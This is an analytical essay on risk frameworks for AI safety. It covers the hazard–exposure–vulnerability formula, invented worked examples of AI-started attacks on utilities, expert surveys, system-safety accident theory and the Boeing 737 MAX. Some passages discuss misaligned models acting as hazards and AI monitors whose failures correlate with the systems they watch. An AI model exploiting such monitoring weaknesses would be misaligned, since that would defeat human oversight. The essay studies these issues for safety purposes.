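# The argument that AI safety research should reduce hazards in the surroundings of AI models

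## Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research on machine learning into four problems. Robustness research builds models that withstand attacks and freak events. Monitoring research finds dangers and misuse while a system runs, and alignment research gets models to pursue goals that people endorse. The fourth problem concerns the software, institutions and rivalries around the model; the authors first called it external safety and later renamed it systemic safety. They argue that unsafe surroundings make AI systems more likely to fail or be misdirected, so machine-learning researchers should work on hazards there as well as on the models. An account of risk ties the four together, and the authors put it in a footnote to their appendix. A hazard, they write there, is a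 factor with the potential to cause harm, and the risk from it is a product of three quantities:

Risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to the hazard × its harmful effect

The paper's example is a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor sooner makes wet floors rarer, which represents external safety. People who heed a warning sign avoid the wet patch and so lower their exposure, which represents monitoring. An elderly person who slips is hurt more than a young adult, so the same floor is less risky for sturdier people, which represents robustness. Alignment has no counterpart in the example, but the paper adds that it keeps systems from creating hazards, so it could be represented by a cleaner who does not spill the water. Both the cleaner and the fan make wet floors rarer, but a careful cleaner prevents only their own spills, while the fan dries the floor whoever spilled the water.

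A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave the product a more careful form:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

- Hazard stands for how severe and how widespread a source of danger is.
- Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with that danger.
- Vulnerability is how easily the exposed thing suffers damage once the danger reaches it.
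- The multiplication sign, in the authors' words, "merely indicates interaction". They call the whole equation notional.

In the paper's example of a chemical plant, the owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The equation covers one hazard at a time. For several hazards, the total risk is the sum of the risks from each, weighted by the hazard's probability. "Widespread" in the hazard term must then mean how common the danger is once it exists, since otherwise the sum would count frequency twice.

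The new version is clearer than the footnote in one respect. The footnote's "harmful effect" combined the severity of the hazard with the frailty of its victim, while Hendrycks and Mazeika made severity part of the hazard term and left frailty as vulnerability. They also divided hazards into inherent ones, which come from the system itself (such as a model that pursues a wrong goal), and systemic ones, which come from the people, organisations, rules and machines around it (such as bad management). They then used this distinction to reassign the four research problems.

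| Research problem | What it lowers, in the 2021 footnote | What it lowers, in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability of systems to hazards | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Exposure to hazards | Exposure |
| Alignment | Hazards that systems create | Prevalence and severity of inherent hazards |
| External or systemic safety | Hazards met in deployment | Hazard, exposure and vulnerability alike |

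The bottom row changed most. The fourth problem lowered one factor in 2021 and all three in 2022. This change follows mostly from how the categories are defined. Alignment is defined by the origin of the hazard and robustness by the factor it lowers, while systemic safety includes anything that reduces danger from the surroundings. Lowering more factors also does not necessarily reduce risk more. Cutting each of the three factors by a tenth reduces the risk by about 27 per cent, while halving a single factor reduces it by 50 per cent.

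The three factors have a longer history in disaster studies, the field that investigates why an earthquake becomes a disaster in one place and not in another. An earthquake creates a risk only if there are buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone that could fail. Nobody can lower the earthquake's magnitude, so practical effort goes into reducing exposure and vulnerability. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) applied this approach to existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. It used the same product with the word "existential" in front, and described the hazard as what kills people, vulnerability as how they die, and exposure as the interface between the two.

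They complained that researchers on existential risk had catalogued hazards, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI, but had paid little attention to exposure and vulnerability. They sorted vulnerabilities and exposures into four classes: those that come with existing (human bodies need a steady supply of food and air), those that come from omission (no working defence against asteroids), those that come from negligence (security flaws built into computer chips that the whole world uses) and those that somebody maintains on purpose (secret software flaws that intelligence services keep open for their own use). They argued that such weaknesses could let an ordinary shock end in catastrophe, the "boring apocalypse" of the title. They also accepted that a hazard could be so large that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that alters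 the laws of nature nearby. Their evidence comes from historical studies of societies that had grown fragile and then fell to small disturbances. This is a good reason to examine exposure and vulnerability, but it is not an estimate of how much of the total risk lies in them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a country's electricity utilities face 10 attack campaigns a year, 4 started by misbehaving AI models and 6 by people. Half of all campaigns get into a utility's systems, and a tenth of those cause an outage. The campaigns are the hazard, the fraction that get in is the exposure, and the fraction of those that cause an outage is the vulnerability. The expected number of outages is 10 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average.

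The country can choose between two measures. With perfect alignment, no model starts a campaign, but people still start 6. Hardening the utilities halves their vulnerability, from a tenth to a twentieth.

| Measure | Campaigns a year | Share that get in | Share of those that cause an outage | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.50 |
| Perfect alignment | 6 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.30 |
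| Hardening | 10 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 0.25 |
| Both | 6 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 0.15 |

The country would have 0.25 outages a year if it halved the number of campaigns, the share that get in or the share that do damage. Because equal proportional cuts prevent the same number of outages, the choice between them depends on cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that perfect alignment costs 8 million and prevents 0.2 outages a year, while hardening costs 20 million and prevents 0.25. Alignment then costs 40 million for each yearly outage prevented, and hardening costs 80 million. If the two prices were swapped, hardening would cost 32 million for each yearly outage prevented, and alignment 100 million.

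Each measure also prevents fewer outages once the other is in place. Alignment prevents 0.2 outages a year on its own, but only 0.1 in a country that has already hardened its utilities. Hardening prevents 0.25 alone and 0.15 after alignment. A country that does both prevents 0.35 outages a year, not the 0.45 that the separate figures add up to, because hardened utilities would have withstood some of the campaigns that alignment stops. Adding up the promised benefits of model research and security research, each calculated as if the other did not exist, therefore overstates their combined benefit.

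For a harm that can happen only once, the pattern reverses. Hendrycks and Mazeika suppose, as a simplification, that an existential catastrophe strikes at a constant average rate, and they measure safety by how long civilisation can expect to last, which is one divided by the yearly rate. If the first outage in the example ended everything, the expected wait for it would be 2 years with neither measure, 3.3 years with alignment, 4 with hardening and 6.7 with both. Alignment adds 1.3 years by itself and 2.7 years on top of hardening, so each measure makes the other more valuable. When outages can repeat, each measure instead reduces the number of outages the other prevents. The argument for systemic safety concerns both repeatable accidents and permanent catastrophes, so both patterns apply to it.

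### Where the multiplication misleads

The utility example is more rigorous than the notional equation behind it, because its factors are a count and two conditional probabilities. The number of campaigns, times the chance that a campaign gets in, times the chance that an intrusion causes an outage, exactly equals the expected number of outages, even if the factors are not independent. The result can be wrong if someone measures a factor on the wrong population, or changes one factor and assumes that the others will stay the same.

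The measurement error arises when the factors are correlated. Suppose that the country has two utilities, which each face 5 campaigns a year. At the well-run one, 2 per cent of intrusions cause an outage, and at the badly run one 18 per cent do, so an analyst who surveys both reports an average vulnerability of a tenth. But a utility that contains intruders badly probably keeps them out badly too. If a fifth of campaigns get into the well-run utility and four fifths get into the other, the average share that get in is still one half, but the country suffers 0.02 outages a year at the first and 0.72 at the second. The total of 0.74 is about 50 per cent more than the 0.5 that the two averages suggest. The analyst averaged vulnerability over utilities, but the formula requires the average over intrusions. The correction favours targeted hardening, because nearly all of the damage happens at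 one utility.

An expected value can also be accurate without showing whether failures are correlated. An average of half an outage a year could mean one utility failing every second year, or a flaw in shared software that takes down twenty utilities together once in forty years. A society can cope with the first far more easily than with the second. Correlation also matters for layered protection, which puts several imperfect safeguards in series, because their combined strength depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

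Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability, and such a hazard, unlike a wet floor, will respond when the vulnerability changes. If hardened utilities provoke attackers into running 15 campaigns a year instead of 10, outages fall only to 0.375, and half of the expected reduction is lost. Attackers might instead turn to hospitals, in which case the electricity figures would improve but the country as a whole would gain little. Hardening may also discourage attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe cybersecurity as a matter of raising attackers' costs, and higher costs could well mean fewer attempts, which would make hardening worth more than the formula suggests. Which of these happens is an empirical question, but an estimate that holds the number of campaigns fixed will be wrong for any hazard directed by a human or artificial mind.

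A further difficulty is that the thing at risk keeps changing. In the 2021 footnote, robustness makes AI systems less vulnerable, which means the AI system is what could be harmed, but in the same sentence alignment stops AI systems from creating hazards, which makes the AI system a danger to others. The thing at risk also changes in the rest of the appendix, which lists four kinds of risk adapted from a US Department of Defense framework: risks to the reliable working of a single system, risks to an organisation's ability to run a system safely, risks to the ability of institutions and society to act prudently, and future versions of all of these.

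In the utility example society is the victim throughout, so some of the research belongs in a different category. Making a model more robust doesn't reduce the grid's vulnerability unless the utility relies on the model, but it may lower the hazard by keeping criminals from hijacking the model for an attack. Better security removes a hazard for a model on an insecure server, but it lowers vulnerability for the utility. This is probably why Hendrycks and colleagues say in the footnote that external safety reduces hazards, and in a table of the same appendix that it reduces vulnerability or exposure. Neither description is wrong, but a sum that mixes them would count the same work twice.

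The division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is loose even when there is only one victim. Liu and colleagues treat superintelligent AI as a hazard, but they also list misaligned AI among the vulnerabilities that people maintain intentionally and AI among society's indirect exposures. They suggest that common infrastructure such as the internet may count as an exposure rather than a vulnerability. This looseness does little harm to their taxonomy, which is meant to widen the search for remedies, but it is a bigger problem for an argument that compares the sizes of the factors, because the result then depends partly on how each item was classified.

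Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer an extended version, which divides the whole product by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover after an accident. They write that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, and that it is zero by definition for permanent catastrophes, which makes the risk infinite. Halving the hazard would still leave the risk infinite, so on this version no safety work would make a difference, yet they urge researchers to repeatedly cut the probability of failure tenfold. The extra term is a reminder that recovery matters, but it does not work as arithmetic. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that accidents in modern systems involve feedback loops and circular causes, which a product of separate factors cannot represent.

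The most important limit for the argument is that the product does not fix the size of its factors. If models and people are equally skilled, perfect alignment prevents more outages than halving vulnerability when models start more than half of the campaigns, and fewer when they start less than half. With 6 campaigns from models and 4 from people, alignment would bring outages down to 0.2 a year, against 0.25 for hardening, which reverses the ranking in the table. Skill matters as much as numbers. If models start 4 campaigns and people start 6, but the models' intrusions cause an outage three times in ten, outages total 0.9 a year, of which models cause 0.6. Alignment prevents all 0.6, while halving vulnerability prevents 0.45. The formula gives sound support to the claims that surroundings contribute to risk and that a safeguard in the surroundings works against hazards from several sources.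 Showing that surroundings matter as much as models would also require measuring the factors.

### Estimating the factors for AI

Engineers already make such measurements using probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and then spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. The method combines the likelihood of adverse events with the severity of their consequences by tracing how one failure leads to the next. In a nuclear plant, analysts estimate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage the reactor core, which shows them where an extra safeguard would help most.

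*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why those numbers are hard to obtain when the hazard is an AI system. An analyst can break a power grid into generators, lines, transformers and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. Neural networks cannot be broken into such components, despite years of research into their internal mechanisms. Their decision procedures are opaque, and fine-tuning or a new release can rewrite them. An advanced system may also discover and exploit ways of failing that the analyst did not anticipate, so its failure rate can change. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. Testing is of limited help because it gives only a partial view of dormant risks, and because harms can grow as they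 spread through connected systems.

Their remedy is to place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of estimating precise probabilities, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each placement. To find hazards, assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the ways it can act, so that the assessment goes beyond the dangers people usually cite. They then trace pathways from those features to effects on society, reconcile theoretical scenarios with test results, and collect the estimates in a report card. Coarse bands are established practice in risk assessment where historical data are scarce, and they are surely better than falsely precise numbers.

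Bands also show that when uncertain factors are multiplied, their uncertainties multiply too. Suppose each factor in the utility example has a band one order of magnitude wide: 3 to 30 campaigns a year, a chance of 0.1 to 1 that a campaign gets in, and a chance of 0.03 to 0.3 that an intrusion causes an outage. The product then spans three orders of magnitude, from 0.009 to 9 outages a year, or from less than one a century to about one every six weeks, which is too wide a range to settle much.

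Uncertainty about the factors affects comparisons between measures less than it affects estimates of total risk. Halving vulnerability halves the risk whatever the true values are, as long as the other factors stay the same, and perfect alignment removes the share of outages that models cause. An analyst could therefore rank the two measures without knowing the total, given an estimate of that share. Records from other industries help least with this estimate, because it depends on how often future models will misbehave and how competently they will do it. They help more with the vulnerability of an ordinary target such as a power grid, whose components have failure rates. The surroundings are therefore easier to measure than the model, which helps anyone who wants to improve them but can also tempt analysts to overrate measures that come with good data.

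### Expert judgement on vulnerability by sector

The other way to estimate the factors is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland and funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors of the economy is to each of 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise.

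Information, national security and finance received the highest vulnerability ratings across most risks. Median ratings were 4 to 5 for the information sector on disinformation and loss of privacy, and for national security on dangerous AI capabilities and on weapons and cyberattacks. Finance was rated especially vulnerable to fraud and to security flaws in AI systems. Health care had medians of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts mostly received 2 to 3, which the researchers link to AI's smaller role there. Agreement was strongest at the top and bottom of the ranking. Consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to match it exactly.

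These ratings are useful evidence that vulnerability differs a great deal between parts of society, but they are poorly suited to the formula. They are ranks, so a sector at 4 is not twice as vulnerable as a sector at 2, and multiplying them by other quantities would not be meaningful. When the researchers asked a parallel question about seven kinds of actor, such as developers and users, they defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together, which combines two factors of the formula. The sectors are also broad. In the definitions published with MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, utilities share a category with shops, warehouses and transport companies, so there is no separate rating for the electricity grid.

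Saeri and colleagues provide evidence on the size of the hazards that is closer to what the argument needs. They asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030. The top level, catastrophic harm, started at more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or equivalent harm, such as to democracy. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. With no new safeguards, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0 per cent and competition 16.6 per cent. Competition, a hazard in the surroundings, therefore matched dangerous capabilities, a hazard of the model, in average severity but had a somewhat lower chance of catastrophic harm.

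The survey describes competition as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so the harm that experts assigned to it must include some harm done by unsafe models. The two entries therefore overlap and are not separate shares of a total. The study also reports that 18 of the 24 risks each carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent would make at least one catastrophe about 85 per cent likely, but the researchers caution against this inference because they did not estimate the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. It would also be a mistake to multiply these severities by the sector ratings, since an expert who estimates the harm from an attack has presumably allowed for how badly defended its targets are.

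The experts also estimated the risks in a world where governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, to 7 per cent. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little over two fifths, to 12 per cent. These figures suggest the panel thought ordinary policy would reduce the risk from competition between developers somewhat more than the risk from the models' own capabilities. This is weak evidence for prioritising one over the other, because the survey described the better world in a single sentence and different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and the researchers acknowledge that such people tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes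 than practised forecasters do.

The written comments support both sides of the argument. Many experts wanted effort concentrated on the few companies that build general-purpose models. The researchers add that one safeguard in a model can reduce harm across many risks at once, which is consistent with the formula. They also argue that safeguards in models will not resolve concentrated markets and self-reinforcing power, and they assign those problems to competition policy, labour protections and government. They did not ask which measures would work or what any of them would cost.

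## Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

The risk formula multiplies factors that an analyst estimates one at a time, and engineers often check a machine the same way, part by part. Researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex technology, think this can miss the danger altogether. They hold that safety is a property of the whole system, which includes the machine, the people who run it, the company that builds it and the rules they must follow. An accident can therefore happen even when every part does what its designer specified. The case for systemic safety rests on this premise, because if reliable parts were enough, researchers could make AI safe by perfecting the model.

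For example, in May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Both drivers made mistakes, but nothing in the car had broken. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's control system could not recognise a lorry in that position, and that Tesla had not designed it to. Brown could have braked at any moment, but the Board also found that the design let drivers neglect the road for long stretches, against Tesla's guidance.

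Dobbe's chapter applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and pioneer of system safety, to AI. Her first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The Tesla crash shows why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary because a system can stay safe when a part fails. If a lift's cable snaps, for example, brakes grip the rails and the passengers survive. Engineers call safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts interact, so they cannot establish it by inspecting each part separately, such as by testing a brake pedal without checking whether the driver is watching the road.

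### Four accounts of how accidents happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine in an unforeseen way. He called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, however rare they are. In a complex system, in his sense, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought that extra safety devices help only to a limited extent, since each one adds interactions, and that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

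In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Perrow to ask what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They describe Chernobyl as an accident in which investigators found no failed component and no departure from procedure, only interactions that the reactor's designers had not intended, but this oversimplifies the findings. The first international review, in 1986, blamed the operators for breaking rules, and a revision in 1992 moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. The Tesla crash is a clearer example of an accident without a broken part.

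James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to a row of Swiss cheese slices. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. Some holes open when a pilot or a nurse makes a mistake. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as a cut in training, and may go unnoticed for years. The remedy is to add defences and find the old weaknesses before someone's mistake combines with them to cause harm.

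Research on high reliability organisations began with the opposite question of why some dangerous operations have so few disasters. Researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and attributed their records to habits of work. In the summary by Kroll and colleagues, such organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, value maintenance as much as novelty, have staff check one another, and investigate failures to improve the system instead of finding someone to blame. This is more hopeful than Perrow's view, since it implies that good organisation can compensate for a complex technology. Hendrycks and colleagues share this hope and suggest that organisations of this kind may one day run machine-learning systems. However, the researchers chose organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and still had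 a disaster.

Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. An investigator who follows her asks which limit the system should have kept within, and who or what should have enforced it. The answer takes the form of a control structure, a diagram in which lawmakers, regulators, managers, operators and software each constrain the level below and receive feedback from it. Dobbe lists four things that each controller needs:

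- a goal, including the safety limits it must enforce;
- a way to act on what it controls;
- a way to observe the state of what it controls;
- a model of how the controlled process behaves, whether in software or in a person's head.

Many accidents begin when a controller's model of the process no longer matches the process itself. The controller can then give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. Analysts can examine the control structure before an accident happens and ask how each controller might make each of these errors.

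Leveson also defines a hazard differently from Hendrycks and Mazeika, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as an airliner pitched towards the ground at low altitude. Under this definition, every hazard belongs to the system as a whole, so the division into inherent and systemic hazards is much less useful. Her theory strongly supports the claim that surroundings matter, but gives little support for separating the model's hazards from those of its surroundings.

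### The Boeing 737 MAX as a control structure

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how competition can undermine safety. They write that Boeing took shortcuts to keep pace with its rivals, and that two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) supports this account and adds a good deal to it. The committee's investigation lasted 18 months and gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the report, so its conclusions come from one party, but its account of the two flights relies on the work of Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators.

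Pressure from Airbus and its new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing produced a twelfth derivative of the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified the 737 in 1967. The new version's larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

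Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to need only Level B training, which requires no simulator, and a conspicuous new system put that at risk. The committee's staff describe how Boeing planned to play down MCAS and decided not to give it an indicator light. They found that pilots did not know about the system because Boeing had references to it removed from their manuals. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the finding that Boeing also withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, and that Boeing employees carried out certification tasks themselves. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing pointed regulators to the record of a similar system on the KC-46, a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

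MCAS took readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the moving tail surface, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with no known faults began to give false readings after take-off. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing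 157 people.

The table sets out the Lion Air crash as a control structure.

| Controller | Means of control | Information it had | How control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS software | Could move the tail surface | Readings from one sensor out of two | Pushed the nose down repeatedly on false readings |
| Pilots of the fatal flight | Could cut power to the tail surface | Many alarms, but no notice that MCAS existed | Did not find the remedy in time |
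| Airline maintenance | Could withdraw or repair the aircraft | A log that listed warnings but omitted the remedy | Returned the aircraft to service with a faulty sensor |
| Boeing's management | Could change the design, the manuals and the training | Among other things, a test pilot's finding that a slow response to MCAS could be catastrophic | Kept the single sensor and told pilots little |
| FAA | Could refuse certification | Incomplete information from Boeing | Certified the aircraft in March 2017 |

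In every row the controller could act but lacked information or did not use it. The staff wrote that the crashes did not come from a single failure, and noted that Boeing and the FAA had both suggested the certification complied with the regulations. An aircraft can therefore meet every rule its regulator checks and still be dangerous.

The MAX is weaker evidence that accidents happen with sound parts, because a sensor failed on each fatal flight and the staff concluded that the MCAS software did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. If the software had compared both sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, the two crashes would probably not have happened. The organisational failures explain why nobody made that change in time. For AI, the case supports work on both models and their surroundings, since better work on the component could have saved 346 people, but the surroundings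 determined whether that work was done.

### What several layers of protection are worth

At the end of their 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues draw their four research problems as slices of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the world, a drawing they call highly simplified. Suppose there are four safeguards, and each fails one time in ten, independently of the others. All four fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000. Layered protection is attractive because it can combine four mediocre safeguards into one very good one.

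Now suppose that some common cause, such as a rushed release, makes all four layers fail at once 1 per cent of the time, and that they fail independently otherwise. The chance of a joint failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0101, or about once in 100. The common cause is a tenth as likely as the failure of any single layer, but it makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely. It also changes which improvements are worth making.

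| Arrangement | All layers fail about once in |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers, each failing 10% of the time | 10,000 |
| The same, with a common cause that defeats all four 1% of the time | 99 |
| Common cause remains, each layer's own failure rate halved | 100 |
| Common cause remains, fifth layer added that the cause also defeats | 100 |
| Common cause halved to 0.5% | 196 |
| Common cause remains, fifth layer added that the cause cannot touch but that fails half of the time | 198 |

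When safeguards share a weakness, halving the failure rate of each one achieves almost nothing, and neither does adding another with the same weakness. Adding a crude safeguard that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, halves the danger. This is a good argument for working on a model's surroundings as well as the model itself, provided the two kinds of protection fail for different reasons.

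Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the common cause raises each layer's failure rate only from 10 per cent to 10.9. An assessor who multiplied the measured rates would expect all the layers to fail together about once in 7,000 trials, when the true rate is once in 99. A thousand trials of the whole system would produce about ten joint failures, enough to show that the estimate was wrong.

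Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why common causes matter especially for software. Hardware wears out at random, so a spare part protects against the failure of the first, and engineers can measure how often each part fails. Software fails systematically, so a design flaw produces the same error in every copy whenever the same conditions arise. Running two copies of a program therefore protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. Khlaaf concludes that methods built around random failures of parts do not suit AI, whose failures depend on what a model has learned as well as how engineers designed it. If one AI model monitors another and both learned from the same data, their failures may well not be independent.

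At Boeing, a single commercial pressure affected three supposedly separate layers of protection: the design, the pilots' training and the information that reached the regulator.

### Swiss cheese against control structures

Leveson objects to models that explain an accident as a chain of events. According to Dobbe, she holds that such models tend to single out technical faults and operators' errors and overlook the conditions behind them. Kroll and colleagues count the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has left behind, because it assumes random failure. That criticism fits the practice of multiplying independent probabilities, but it applies less to Reason's account, in which the old, unnoticed holes include managers' decisions that can weaken several slices at once. The common cause in the table is a latent condition of this kind.

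Even on a generous reading of Reason, the two approaches treat safeguards differently. In the Swiss cheese model, the hazard comes from outside and the slices can only stop it or let it through. MCAS was a safeguard meant to keep the nose from rising too far, but it pushed the noses of two aircraft down until they crashed. A control structure can easily represent this kind of failure because any controller in it can give an unsafe command.

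They also differ over whether an extra layer can do harm. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) examines the refuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper compares a plain design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. A conventional event tree, which follows each possible sequence of successes and failures to its outcome, shows that the additions lower the risk. But a poorly explained monitor can confuse operators, the more complicated task demands more skill, and conflicts between the AI system, its monitor and human judgement require new procedures. The paper concludes that the extra layers could raise the total risk. It did not measure any of these effects, so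 the case shows only that such an increase is possible.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend layered defences in their 2022 paper, but they also reject the search for a single root cause. The two positions are compatible if researchers use layers as a rule of thumb for design and analyse control structures to check whether the layers work. A researcher who adopts only the Swiss cheese model from their agenda, without this check, will overestimate the value of adding another layer.

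### Indirect causes in AI development

Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude from the systems view that it is simplistic to demand that every piece of safety research show a direct effect on some failure. Research may also help by changing the conditions in which failures arise, and the indirect factors they list include the following.

- Safety culture is the attitude of a system's creators towards safety, which they treat as the most important factor to put right.
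- The cost of safety features matters because designers include more of them when they are cheap.
- Alarm fatigue sets in when operators receive so many warnings that they begin to ignore them, and better monitoring tools can reduce it.
- Inspection and preventive maintenance make failures less likely, and cutting them back makes failures more likely.

The list also includes the size and computing budget of safety teams, the rewards a field offers for safety work, leaders' judgement, pressure for output, competition, and regulation.

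Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike those a system normally meets. It directly improves safety by revealing new ways a system can fail, keeping operators away from some hazards, adding a layer of defence, and allowing a system to switch into a safe mode. They also expect better detectors to help indirectly by reducing alarm fatigue, automating parts of problem reports, and making safety features and inspections cheaper.

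Whether a detector has these effects depends on its error rate and on the people who answer the alarms. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company handles a million sessions with a model, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector that catches 99 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent, about one in eleven will be. Installing the first detector where there was none creates alarm fatigue, while replacing it with the second reduces it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for detectors with few false alarms, but how many false alarms a company can handle also depends on its staffing, which is not part of the detector.

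Hendrycks and Mazeika are right that a rule admitting only direct effects would exclude work on culture and incentives, which can be decisive, as the 737 MAX shows. But their alternative lets a researcher claim an indirect benefit for nearly anything, because almost any tool might make some safety feature cheaper. These claims need their own test, such as whether companies that received the tool used it and acted on the results.

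### The charge that the agenda still centres on models

Critics from the system safety tradition agree that a model's surroundings matter but argue that AI safety researchers do not take the point far enough. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Developers can correct bias in the model's output, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. He also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A more accurate model would have accused fewer families, but those still accused would have needed a proper way to contest the accusation, which is a matter of law and administration.

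*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares real accidents with an influential 2016 list of AI safety problems. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, and the test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards what their drivers had been doing but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the National Transportation Safety Board named an inadequate safety culture as the official cause, but the Board actually gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the company's weak oversight and culture as contributing factors. Either way, a list of technical problems would have directed attention to the software alone.

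Their criticism applies less to the 2021 agenda, which added a fourth problem for this reason. They also chose a few well-known cases, and transport investigators routinely look for organisational causes, so the cases cannot show how often AI accidents have such causes. Larger collections of incidents do not yet settle the question. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, pairs harms with the main failure in each incident, but its authors caution that the pairing shows an association, not a cause.

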